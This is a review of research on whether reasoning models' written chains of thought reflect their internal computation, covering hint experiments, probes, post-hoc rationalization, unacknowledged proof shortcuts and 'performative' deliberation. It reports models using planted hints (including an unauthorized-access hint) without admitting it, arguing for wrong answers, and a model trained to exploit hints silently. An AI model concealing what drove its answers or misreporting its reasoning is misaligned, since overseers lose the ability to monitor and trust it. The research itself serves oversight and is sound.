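# Reasoning models in science: how their written reasoning relates to their internal computation

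## Written reasoning, internal computation and how faithfulness is defined

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long series of steps before it answers. The text before the answer is the reasoning trace, which much of the literature also calls the chain of thought. On a hard chemistry problem, the trace may run to several pages of rules, trial calculations, corrections and fresh starts. A chemist who has the trace, and not just the answer, can check the derivation line by line, find the bad step, and perhaps learn something from the good ones.

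Many researchers assume that the written steps are the steps by which the model got its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought by what they claimed about it. In 21.7% of the papers, the method or the safety argument depended on the written steps being a true account of the model's computation. Among the 35 medical papers, the share was 40%.

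### How a model produces its trace

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, layer by layer. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer below, mixes in information from earlier tokens, and passes the result up. The top layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

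A model has the same number of layers however hard the problem is, which limits how many dependent operations it can perform before it outputs a token. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) reviews the theory that a single pass cannot in general carry out computations whose depth grows with the input, such as an open-ended search. Writing tokens gets around this limit. The paper cites Merrill and Sabharwal's result that an idealized transformer allowed to write t(n) tokens on an input of length n can simulate any t(n)-step computation on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

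Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, make the same point based on the model's architecture. Information moves only upward through the layers, so a result computed near the top can get back to the bottom only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it in again. For a long enough chain of dependent steps, the trace therefore has to serve as working memory. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), describes some direct evidence of this: "iteration heads", components that attend to the model's latest written step to produce the next one.

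But a model does not have to use its trace this way on a question it can answer in one pass. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between needing to think out loud and merely tending to do so. Where there is no need, the trace may be only a report, accurate or not, that the model writes alongside a computation or after it. A single trace can also serve as memory for a long multiplication and include a somewhat tidied report on why the model chose that method. Reinforcement learning does not ensure that such reports are accurate, since it typically rewards the final answer and not the accuracy of the trace as a description.

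### What it means for a trace to be faithful

A faithful explanation is usually defined as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) takes this definition from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020). A reasoning trace is therefore faithful if it correctly describes what the model relied on to reach its answer.

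A reasoning trace can be sound and reach the correct answer but still be unfaithful. Suppose a student asks a model for the age of a piece of wood that retains one eighth of its original carbon-14, and gives the half-life as 5,730 years. The model writes that one eighth is half of a half of a half, so three half-lives have passed, and three times 5,730 is 17,190. It correctly answers 17,190 years. But suppose the training data contained this exercise hundreds of times, and the activations held "17,190" as soon as the model had read the question, through a plain association between "one eighth", "carbon-14" and that number. Suppose also that the model still answers 17,190 when someone edits the trace to say that two half-lives have passed. The trace is then a post-hoc rationalization, which is reasoning that justifies an answer the model reached in another way.

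A worse model might divide 5,730 by eight, write that it is doing so, and answer 716 years. Its trace would be a perfectly faithful description of the computation, even though the physics is nonsense.

People often confuse faithfulness with correctness, validity and grounding. Correctness is a property of the answer, while validity is a property of the argument. Nwadike and colleagues call a trace valid when each step is correct by the rules of its field and the steps are consistent with one another and with the conclusion. Grounding applies to single statements. "The wood retains one eighth of its carbon-14" is grounded if the wood does retain that much, whether or not the model used the statement. A reader can check all three properties without looking inside the model, and could find that the carbon-14 trace has all of them without learning where the number came from.

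Usefulness for monitoring is a separate property that depends on who is reading the trace and what for. A monitor is a person or program that reads traces to catch some specified thing. The carbon-14 trace would be useful to a monitor that looks for arithmetic errors, but not to one that looks for memorized exam questions. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference between faithfulness and usefulness for monitoring in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They had an open reasoning model, DeepSeek-14B, examine code for security holes, and found a pattern in its activations that went with the written step of identifying a vulnerability. Setting that pattern to its average value changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random patterns. This is borderline evidence (p = 0.051) that what the step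 describes contributed to the answer. Yet a jury of three language models, which saw the code, the trace, the answer and even the reference answer, gave an analysis the same grade as human reviewers only 42% of the time, less than the 53% it would have scored by always answering "correct".

Their second study had the opposite result. A monitor could detect when a planted hint had changed a model's answer, but a rule based only on the final answer did equally well. Seven analyses of the activations failed to isolate a compact mechanism, so it remains unclear whether the reasoning traces are faithful.

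### Four requirements, and a dispute about one of them

Barez and colleagues break faithfulness down into four requirements, including causal relevance and causal dependence. A step lacks causal relevance if an experimenter can replace it with its negation and still get the same answer. Causal dependence requires the conclusion to rest on the reasoning in the trace, not on some other factor. The carbon-14 trace fails both requirements, but other traces may fail only the first. For example, a model may write that the long side of a triangle is 16, then use the right value, 13, two lines later without comment. The wrong line had no effect on the answer, but the answer may still depend on the rest of the trace.

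A trace is complete if it includes every causally critical factor. The trace in the carbon-14 case is incomplete because it omits one such factor, the memorized exercise. A trace is sound if its steps meet the field's standards of good reasoning, as they do in this case.

Barez and colleagues call the four requirements jointly necessary, but they also grant that soundness is not strictly required, since a model can reason badly and describe that reasoning accurately. These two claims conflict in the case of the model that divided by eight. It seems better to treat soundness as another name for validity and define faithfulness by the other three requirements.

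The main dispute is over how complete a trace must be to count as faithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a transformer's computation runs in many components at once, so any written account of it has to compress and select. An omission may therefore show only that the trace is incomplete. Barez and colleagues accept part of this objection. Under their definition, a faithful trace must identify the causally important factors and how they relate, but it need not describe every internal operation. This leaves open which factors are important enough to include. The choice is easy when a memorized answer alone determines the output. But Pan and colleagues report that memorized facts, rules of thumb and stepwise calculation often operate side by side in the same model, and deciding which of these a trace must mention then requires judgment.

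One way to make the judgment less subjective is to test whether a trace helps predict the model's other answers. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures faithfulness by how much a trace helps a second model predict the first model's answer to a slightly altered question. A reader who believed the carbon-14 trace would expect the model to answer 22,920 years for wood that retains one sixteenth of its original carbon-14. If the model has memorized only the original exercise and gives a different number, the trace has misled that reader.

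### Three hypotheses about where the reasoning takes place

The argument over traces stems from a more basic disagreement about what reasoning in a language model consists of. Wang (2026) sets out three hypotheses in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*.

Under the first hypothesis, H1, reasoning takes place mainly in the model's activations as they develop from layer to layer and token to token, and the written trace reveals only part of it. If so, commitment to an answer should often be detectable in the activations before it appears in the text, and intervening on the activations should change the outcome even where the trace is incomplete. Under H2, the written text itself carries the reasoning, so changes to its content should have the strongest effects, and commitment should keep pace with what the model has written. Under H0, the benefit comes from the extra computation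 alone, since more tokens mean more passes through the network. The content of the tokens is secondary, so meaningless filler should recover most of the benefit.

The evidence on filler is mixed. Lanham and colleagues replaced traces with rows of dots and saw no gain in accuracy. But Pan and colleagues cite work by Pfau and colleagues (2024) in which models solved reasoning tasks while writing only dots. Training may explain the difference, since Barez and colleagues note that the gains in Pfau's work came particularly with dense supervision. H0 therefore describes something transformers can learn to do, though apparently not what the assistant model in Lanham's 2023 experiment was doing.

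Most experiments cannot distinguish between the hypotheses, because asking a model to write a trace changes the text, the internal states and the amount of computation together. Wang proposes pairing each manipulation with a control. A change to the relevant content of the text is compared with text that lacks that content but uses the same amount of computation, and a targeted change to the activations is compared with a sham change. A further condition only adds computation. With these controls, different methods performed best on different tasks.

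| Task | Best approach at equal cost | Lead over runner-up (points of accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K-Platinum) | Working on internal states | 1.9 |
| Questions that combine several documents (HotpotQA) | Working on the written text | 2.3 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | Adding computation | 3.4 |
| Writing code (HumanEval+) | No clear winner | 0.6 |

These leads are small, and one is partly a product of the HotpotQA set-up, which made success depend on a visible plan. The causal tests on the school problems are stronger evidence. Removing the internal state Wang had identified lowered the score by 8.6 points more than a sham removal did, and restoring it recovered 6.3 points more than a random patch did. The paper concludes, more cautiously than its title suggests, that internal states are the best default assumption and that the answer varies with the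 task. That variation matters a good deal for science. Recalling a drug's target and working through a twenty-step derivation both count as "reasoning" on a benchmark, but there is no reason to expect the trace to play the same part in each.

### Tools for testing a trace

The question of whether a model's written reasoning reflects its internal computation took its present form in 2023. Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in multiple-choice prompts so that the correct answer was always in the same position. Models then tended to choose that position, accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the written explanations never mentioned the pattern. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues altered the written reasoning instead of the question.

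Lanham and colleagues used the basic form of text intervention. They cut the trace short, inserted a mistake, reworded it or replaced it with filler, then checked whether the answer changed. A step is load-bearing if altering it changes the final answer. In the simplest version, forced answering, the experimenter cuts the trace and makes the model answer at once. Lanham and colleagues found that the trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. They acknowledged that, without separate access to the model's real reasoning, such tests can rule out particular kinds of unfaithfulness but cannot certify a trace as faithful. Barez and colleagues add that an edited trace may be text the model would never have written, so a changed answer may reflect confusion rather than reliance on the missing step.

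Other tools examine the activations directly. One is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from them. In the carbon-14 case, a probe that could read "17,190" before the model had written a word would show that the answer was available early. To test whether activations affect the output, researchers can use activation patching. They run the model on two inputs, copy some activations from the first run into the second, and let the second run continue. If its output shifts toward that of the first run, the copied activations had a causal role.

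Researchers also try to break activations down into features, which are directions or units that each tend to represent one recognizable concept, such as a benzene ring. They can then draw an attribution graph of which features influenced which others on one prompt. Saliency takes less computation and uses gradients to estimate how sensitive the answer is to each token. It measures the effect of very small changes, which may not match the effect of removing a token.

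Probe results are easy to over-interpret, because a network may carry information that it never uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, show this in an image model that counts shapes. In the last layers, a probe could read the total count from the positions of the shapes with over 90% accuracy, yet patching those positions did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly at those positions, but copying one shape's activations from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that by the last layers the network no longer passes information from those positions to the one that produces the answer.

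The same gap appears in individual features. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranked features by how much a probe relied on them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's output was to them. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the output far more often than removing the same number that ranked high only on the first.

Probes can also mislead when a model is reading a reasoning trace, because they may detect only what the model has just read. Li and colleagues used probes on a model's activations to tell whether a trace contained a given step of security reasoning, and scored between 0.84 and 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the model was rereading the trace at the time, and a classifier given only the text did about as well.

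### Why science makes a good testing ground

In scientific tasks, it is often possible to check definitively whether a step in the trace is true, which can't be done for much of what people ask language models. If a trace describes a molecule as having two rings, software can count the rings. If it quotes a stretch of DNA, a program can search for that stretch in the sequence, and anyone can redo a calculation. Nwadike and colleagues recommend such mechanical checks over judgments of plausibility wherever a field allows them. An experimenter can also alter the object, by swapping one chemical group or one base, and often knows beforehand how the right answer should change.

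Checking a claim against the object can establish whether the claim is grounded, but not whether the model relied on it. The carbon-14 trace would pass every such check. Establishing reliance requires intervening on the question, the trace or the activations.

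## Whether models admit that a planted hint changed their answer

The simplest way to intervene on a question is to add a hint. If a model answers D to the plain question but C when a hint points to C, the hint very probably changed the answer, and a reader can check whether the trace mentions it. Researchers seldom know for certain what influenced a model's answer, but in this case they know one factor because they planted it.

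### The 2025 experiment on Claude and DeepSeek-R1

Anthropic published the best-known test of this kind in 2025, in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. The paper tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and GPQA. MMLU covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions that experts wrote to be hard for outsiders to guess.

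Each model answered every question twice, once as written and once with a hint. There were six kinds of hint:

- a remark that a Stanford professor favors one option
- a suggestion that the model itself had already chosen it
- a visual pattern that picks it out
- metadata attached to the question, with the answer inside
- grading code that gives away the expected answer
- a message that the model has gained unauthorized access to the system, followed by the answer

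A case counts as hint use if the model chose another option without the hint and the hinted option with it. This excludes questions that the model answered with the hinted option even without the hint, because the hint may not have affected those answers. The score is the share of hint-use cases in which the model mentions the hint in its trace.

The score also needs a correction for chance. A model's answer to the same question can vary between runs, so some switches to the hinted option happen by chance, and omitting a hint that had no effect should not lower the score. Switches to the unhinted options show how common chance switches are. Suppose that on 100 four-option questions a model switches to the hinted option 30 times and to the other two options 10 times in total. If chance switches are spread evenly across the options, about 5 of the 30 happened by chance and the hint caused 25.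 If 10 traces mention the hint, the corrected score is 10 out of 25, or 40%, instead of the raw 33%.

Across the six kinds of hint, the score averaged 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. For unauthorized-access hints, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for DeepSeek-R1. Traces that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Mentions also tended to be less common on harder questions.

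Anthropic suspected that the questions were too easy to make the models depend on their traces, and that training on harder problems might help. It took an earlier snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and trained it on difficult mathematics and coding problems with outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers. The share of cases in which the model mentioned the hint at first rose by 63% of its starting value on MMLU and 41% on GPQA. It then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA, despite much more training. Rewarding correct answers was not enough to make the model mention hints reliably, and later work has trained on the content of the traces.

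A further test rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. It learned to choose them on more than 99% of prompts, but in over half of the test settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Often it argued for the wrong answer in its trace instead. In Anthropic's illustration, a medical question asks what increases cancer risk, the hint points to fish, and the model argues at length that fish increases the risk.

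These were all exam questions that the models could answer without much written work. Anthropic notes that on harder tasks a model may have to write down what it relies on. The low rates of admitting the hint are therefore weak evidence about long derivations that a model could not complete in a single pass.

### Newer models, and cues that arrive through tools

Later studies report higher rates, though much of the increase may come from how researchers measure them. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, using 300 MMLU questions and the 198-question GPQA Diamond subset. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. Models switched answers 10,276 times in response to the five text-based kinds of hint, and their traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale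 and was almost unrelated to model size.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its 2025 figure. Young suggests three reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the served model may have changed since then, and the judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgment. The choice of judge greatly affects scores even within the same data set.

| Hint | Switches | Acknowledged, per Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, per keyword search and panel |
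|---|---|---|---|
| Model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Stanford professor | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grading system | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

In one method, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace depended on the hint to reach its answer. The other method counted any trace with certain phrases, such as one about what the professor believes, as an admission, and a panel of three models judged only the rest. If a trace reports the professor's view but then argues for the same option on other grounds, the second method counts it as an admission, while the first might not. This difference probably explains much of the gap in the professor row. Rankings within one study are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

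Two comparisons are less sensitive to this. The first is between reasoning traces and the final answers shown to the user. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of traces in Young's data referred to the hint, against 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93% and zero. Someone who reads only the final answer would usually see no mention of the hint. The second comparison is between reasoning models and ordinary language models. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often, even after allowing for false positives.

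An AI agent, which works through software tools, is more likely to encounter outside information in a file or a search result than in a hint inside the question. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) planted information about a person's preferences, such as that the person was politically liberal. They put the same words either in the user's message or in the output of a tool. The model then had to respond on a related matter, such as a county vote on resettling refugees.

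A trace counted only if it stated a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, which is a stricter criterion than a mention. For all 15 open-weight models, traces included that decision less often when the cue came from a tool. The drop ranged from 8 percentage points (GLM 5.2) to 77 (OLMo 3.1-32B). Traces also included it less often when the model had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history than when it read a summary. Misreading probably isn't the whole explanation, since all 11 models that took a separate reading test identified the preference more than 80% of the time.

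Some of the largest gaps are less alarming than they look because OLMo seldom followed the tool cues. Gema and colleagues therefore also measured the share of all runs with a cue in which the answer followed the preference but the trace recorded no decision to follow it. This share was 3 to 21 points higher for cues from tools than for cues from the user. Telling the models to attribute all relevant information to its source narrowed that gap on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models mentioned the user's cues less often. The experiment covered opinions and styles of answer, and nobody has shown that models would also fail to mention a colleague's guess at a melting point found in a lab file.

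### Looking for the hint in the activations

All of these tests compare what a model writes with what it does. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, instead looked for the hint's influence inside three small models. Qwen-3-8B is a reasoning model. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B are ordinary language models, which they told to write out their steps. The questions came from MMLU and from sets of school science, algebra and common-sense questions.

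They sorted the responses by comparing the hinted and plain versions. A response is "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted option, "resistant" if it kept an answer that differed from the hint, and "aligned" if it would have picked the hinted option anyway. Resistant cases are easy to identify from the final answer. Motivated and aligned cases both end in the hinted option, so telling them apart requires knowing what the model would have answered without the hint.

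For the expert and metadata hints, Mirtaheri and Belkin discarded every trace that contained the word "hint", "expert" or "metadata". They then trained probes on the activations just before the first token of the trace and just after the last. For comparison, GPT-5-nano read the whole trace and judged whether the hint had swayed the answer. Without using any of the trace, the early probes separated motivated from aligned cases about as well as GPT-5-nano did. The late probes did better than GPT-5-nano, clearly for Qwen and Gemma and by a smaller margin for Llama. When the task was to pick motivated cases out of all three categories, the early probes scored between 65% and 82%, where 50% is chance.

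The probes' early success could mean that the model settles on the hinted option at the start and spends the trace defending it. But motivated and aligned cases differ in whether the hint matches the answer the model would probably give without it. A probe could therefore also succeed by detecting that match, or the model's uncertainty, before the model has settled on an answer. The comparison with GPT-5-nano was also uneven, because the probes were trained on thousands of labelled examples and GPT-5-nano had only a written description of the task. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open whether the features their probes use cause the behavior.

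In Qwen's 20th layer, on MMLU questions with an expert's hint, a probe could identify the option named in the hint with 99% accuracy at the start of the trace. Accuracy fell close to the chance level of 25% midway and climbed back to 95% near the end. Qwen apparently returns to the hint as it approaches its answer, even though the trace never mentions it. But at the end of the trace, the probes could recover the hint even when the model went on to ignore it, so the activations can contain information that doesn't determine the output, as with the shape-counting image model.

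In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, to exploit hints silently, so they knew that its written reasoning was incomplete. The trained model answered 98% of questions correctly with hints and 38% without, and its traces gave plausible reasoning that never mentioned a hint.

They used transcoders, auxiliary networks that reproduce a model's internal computation out of recognizable features, to find what the retraining had changed. The transcoders had been trained on the original Gemma, so wherever they failed to reproduce the retrained model's activations, the retraining had presumably added something new. These failures were concentrated in layers 20 to 23. Two features were active on every prompt tested in the retrained model but never in the original.

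The pattern of failures was almost the same whether the hint was right or wrong (a correlation of 0.971), and Singhal and Kumar take this as proof that the model conceals hints regardless of their content. Their final result weakens that conclusion. The part of the change specific to hints was about ten times smaller than the total, and the transcoders could not separate it from harmless changes in format. A change in format would also look the same with right and wrong hints. The study locates where training changed the model, but the mechanism for hiding hints may or may not be there.

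### Contradictions and shortcuts without any hint

Planted hints are artificial, and models might omit them because nothing like them occurs in normal use. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for similar behavior with ordinary questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of comparisons such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where one answer must be yes and the other no. Each model answered every question ten times.

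They flagged a pair of questions as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned toward yes or toward no on that whole family of questions, and its errors went in the direction of that lean. For example, when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared hemispheres and correctly answered no. When asked the reverse, it often argued that "south of" is meaningless for places on different continents, and wrongly answered no.

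GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, with 13.5% of pairs flagged, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 6.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.14%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, allowed 1,024 tokens of reasoning, had 0.04%. Human checkers still found about 2% of the pairs ambiguous after filtering. That is higher than the best models' rates, so ambiguous pairs could account for much of those rates, but not for GPT-4o-mini's 13.5%.

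Another explanation is that rewording a question leads the model to recall different facts. Models often changed the facts, for example by giving one film two release dates. But in the median model with enough flagged pairs, 18% of those pairs showed a change in the argument without such a change in the facts. Arcuschin and colleagues also trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B's activations from before it began to reason. The best probe accounted for about two thirds of the variation between families of questions in how strongly the model leaned toward yes. Some of the lean is therefore present before the trace begins, though the probe does not show that this early lean affects the answer.

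Their second test used 215 problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. They kept only solutions with the correct final answer. A judge model then checked each step for obviously invalid deductions that advanced the solution but that the solving model never acknowledged, and a person reviewed every flagged solution. In one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning had to find every n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. It tried one example for n = 2, which failed, then correctly concluded that no n above 1 works, citing a "careful examination of the constraints" that did not appear in the trace.

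| Model | Reversed comparisons flagged | Correct Putnam solutions with a confirmed shortcut | Same, per a second judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% | 13 of 69 (19%) | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 0.04% | 5 of 114 (4%) | 23% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% | 3 of 81 (4%) | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 0.37% | 2 of 172 (1%) | 10% |
| Qwen 72B | – | 10 of 41 (24%) | 43% |
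| QwQ 32B Preview, reasoning | – | 1 of 115 (1%) | 17% |

The table recalculates the confirmed rates for the last two models from the paper's counts. The paper prints 8.7% and 2.4%, which match those counts only with the two denominators swapped, and elsewhere it lists 51 correct solutions for Qwen 72B instead of 41. Either way, the reasoning model in each pair has fewer shortcuts. The actual number of shortcuts is much less certain, because the second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found several times as many.

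It is debatable whether a shortcut is unfaithful or merely bad mathematics. A trace that shows a guess describes the guess accurately, just as the model that divided 5,730 by eight described its own mistake. Arcuschin and colleagues generated two new solutions for each problem on which Claude had taken a shortcut. Of these 26 solutions, 17 again contained a shortcut, and only 5 of those 17 reached the right answer. That looks more like guessing than a hidden route to the solution. The claim to have examined the constraints is different, because no such work appears in the trace.

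### What an omission shows

The main objection to hint tests, raised by Zaman and Srivastava, is that a trace that omits the hint may only be incomplete. On questions that require combining several facts, they found that many traces that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness, including more than half in some models. Models with larger inference budgets mentioned the hint more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. Zaman and Srivastava also separated the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the written steps, and found that an unmentioned hint can influence the answer through those steps. For instance, a model might select arguments that favor the hinted option and then base its answer on them.

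This shows that a trace can omit the hint without being decorative. It does less to show that such a trace explains the answer. In the paired design, the hint is what changed the answer, so a trace that omits it leaves out what a reader would most want to know. A shortage of tokens cannot be the general cause of these omissions, because Anthropic's traces that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it.

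In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) also object that models fall for hints less often as they improve, so hint tests run out of cases. This has not yet happened with open models, which switched to the hinted answer in 20% to 45% of hinted runs in Young's study. The paper's proposed alternative, which does not require tricking the model, is a form of the prediction test applied earlier to the carbon-14 trace.

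They gave 18 models short profiles, such as a patient's age, chest pain and test results, and asked for a yes-or-no judgment with an explanation. A second model then predicted the first model's answer for a similar profile from the same data set, differing in at most two features. It made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

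NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If an explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, it closes 6 of the 20 missing points, an NSG of 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of profiles, every model scored above zero, from 11% to 37%. The average was highest for diabetes diagnosis, at 43%, and lowest for moral dilemmas, at 6%. The conclusion also held when the predictor saw reasoning traces instead of the explanations written for users.

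So explanations carry real information about behavior, but not necessarily because the model has access to its own workings. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, and the score fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points, for example from 34.2% to 31.2% for the Qwen 3 family. The replacement explanations kept roughly nine tenths of the benefit, even though they could not have been describing the first model's computation. Most of the gain seems to come from stating sensible criteria that many models share, and a small but consistent remainder from something like self-knowledge.

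*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, takes a more skeptical view, arguing that self-explanations are unlikely to reflect real introspection. It also argues that existing tests suit them badly because the same model can give different answers and explanations to the same prompt. Mayne and colleagues measured this effect for two models. With Qwen3-32B, a perfect predictor of the model's most common answers would have reached an NSG of only 78%. The actual score was 36%, so randomness explains less than half of the shortfall.

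Some explanations made prediction worse. In 5% to 15% of cases, the explanation led all five predictor models to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 faced a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. It chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women switched places, it chose to swerve despite that principle.

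## How early the answer is settled on science exam questions

Hint tests can show that a trace leaves out something that affected the answer, but not when the model arrived at that answer. A trace can also mislead readers about this timing through performative reasoning, which is continued deliberation in the text after the model is internally confident of its answer. For example, a model's activations may indicate option C from the first sentence, while the text presents all four options as still open for two pages.

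In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied how early the answer is settled in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They used two exams with four options per question. The easier exam was MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up version of MMLU with 5,280 usable questions, most of which test recall. The harder was GPQA-Diamond, whose biology, chemistry and physics questions usually take several linked steps to answer.

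### Three ways to read a partial trace

Boppana and colleagues stopped reasoning traces at various points and tried to predict which letter the model would eventually give, whether or not that letter was correct. They made this prediction in three ways and compared how early each succeeded.

The monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the question, the options and the reasoning trace so far, and predicted which option the model would choose. It was instructed not to solve the question itself, and to reply "N/A" if the text showed no leaning toward any option. Going through the options one by one did not count as a leaning.

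In forced answering, the experimenters inserted the marker that ends the reasoning and the opening words of an answer, then recorded the probabilities the model itself gave to A, B, C and D as the next token. For the third method, they trained a probe on activations from traces cut at random points.

The scores of these methods are not directly comparable. A probe always names a letter and is right about a quarter of the time by chance, whereas the monitor can answer "N/A", which never matches the final answer. The monitor's score therefore reflects what the text reveals rather than what a well-informed reader could guess. Gemini could probably answer many MMLU questions on its own, and so predict R1's answers quite well.

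### Why the probe has to look at many tokens

An ordinary linear probe reads the activations at a single token. Averaged over all positions in R1's MMLU traces, the best one predicted the final answer 31.85% of the time, not far above chance. An attention probe, which draws on all the tokens so far, reached 87.98%.

In its simplest form, an attention probe gives each token j a weight that depends on its activations hⱼ:

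aⱼ = exp(q·hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q·hₖ)

The score for each letter c is then a weighted sum over the tokens:

s_c = Σⱼ aⱼ (v_c·hⱼ)

Training sets the vector q, which determines how much weight the probe gives each token, and the vectors v_c, which determine what information it extracts from them. Suppose a trace is 400 tokens long so far, and only three of them, each at the end of a sentence, carry strong information about the answer. A linear probe applied to token 400, a comma, finds nothing, but the attention probe can give nearly all its weight to the three useful tokens. The attention probe's success suggests that R1 does not store its current answer at every position.

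A more flexible probe might compute answers itself instead of reading them from the model's activations. To rule this out, Boppana and colleagues trained one on random labels, and it scored 28.24%. That control is weak, because no probe could predict random labels on new questions. The broadly similar results from forced answering, which needs no training, are more reassuring. The MMLU probes also worked on GPQA-Diamond without retraining, though less well, averaging 67.8% for R1 and 50.7% for GPT-OSS.

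### The performativity rate

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer well from the very beginning of the trace, while the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started low and improved gradually. To put a number on the difference, Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the curves rise:

performativity rate = |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

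Suppose that on an easy exam, the probe's accuracy rises in a straight line from 80% at the start of the trace to 95% at the end, and the monitor's rises from 15% to 95%. The slopes are 0.15 and 0.80 per trace, so the rate, which is the difference between them, is 0.65. On a hard exam, the probe goes from 35% to 85% and the monitor from 25% to 77%. The slopes are 0.50 and 0.52, and the rate is 0.02. Real accuracy curves aren't straight, so the paper smooths them with a quadratic fit and averages the difference in slope over successive 5% stretches of the trace. The same formula works with forced answering in place of the probe.

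| Model and exam | Probe against monitor | Forced answering against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between MMLU and GPQA-Diamond is very sharp for R1 but much weaker for GPT-OSS, whose rate of 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond is well above zero and more than half its MMLU figure. The probe's poor transfer to the harder exam can't fully explain this rate, since forced answering gives 0.185. GPT-OSS writes fewer steps, which makes its curves noisier, but the simplest interpretation is that much of its reasoning on hard science questions is performative too.

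The rate can also be near zero when the text leaves information out. If the probe rose from 50% to 90% and the monitor from 30% to 70%, the slopes would be equal and the rate zero, even though the monitor trailed by 20 points throughout. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe and forced answering stayed somewhat ahead of the monitor.

Two of R1's MMLU traces show the variation within the averages. One question asks what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave option B more than 90% as soon as R1 had read the prompt. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, during which the probe's reading did not change. The other question asks what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe first favored B, which fits the older Python 2, and its confidence in B rose to 90% as R1 went through the options. At step 38, R1 wrote that the two versions differ,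 and both the text and the probe switched to another option.

### Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question

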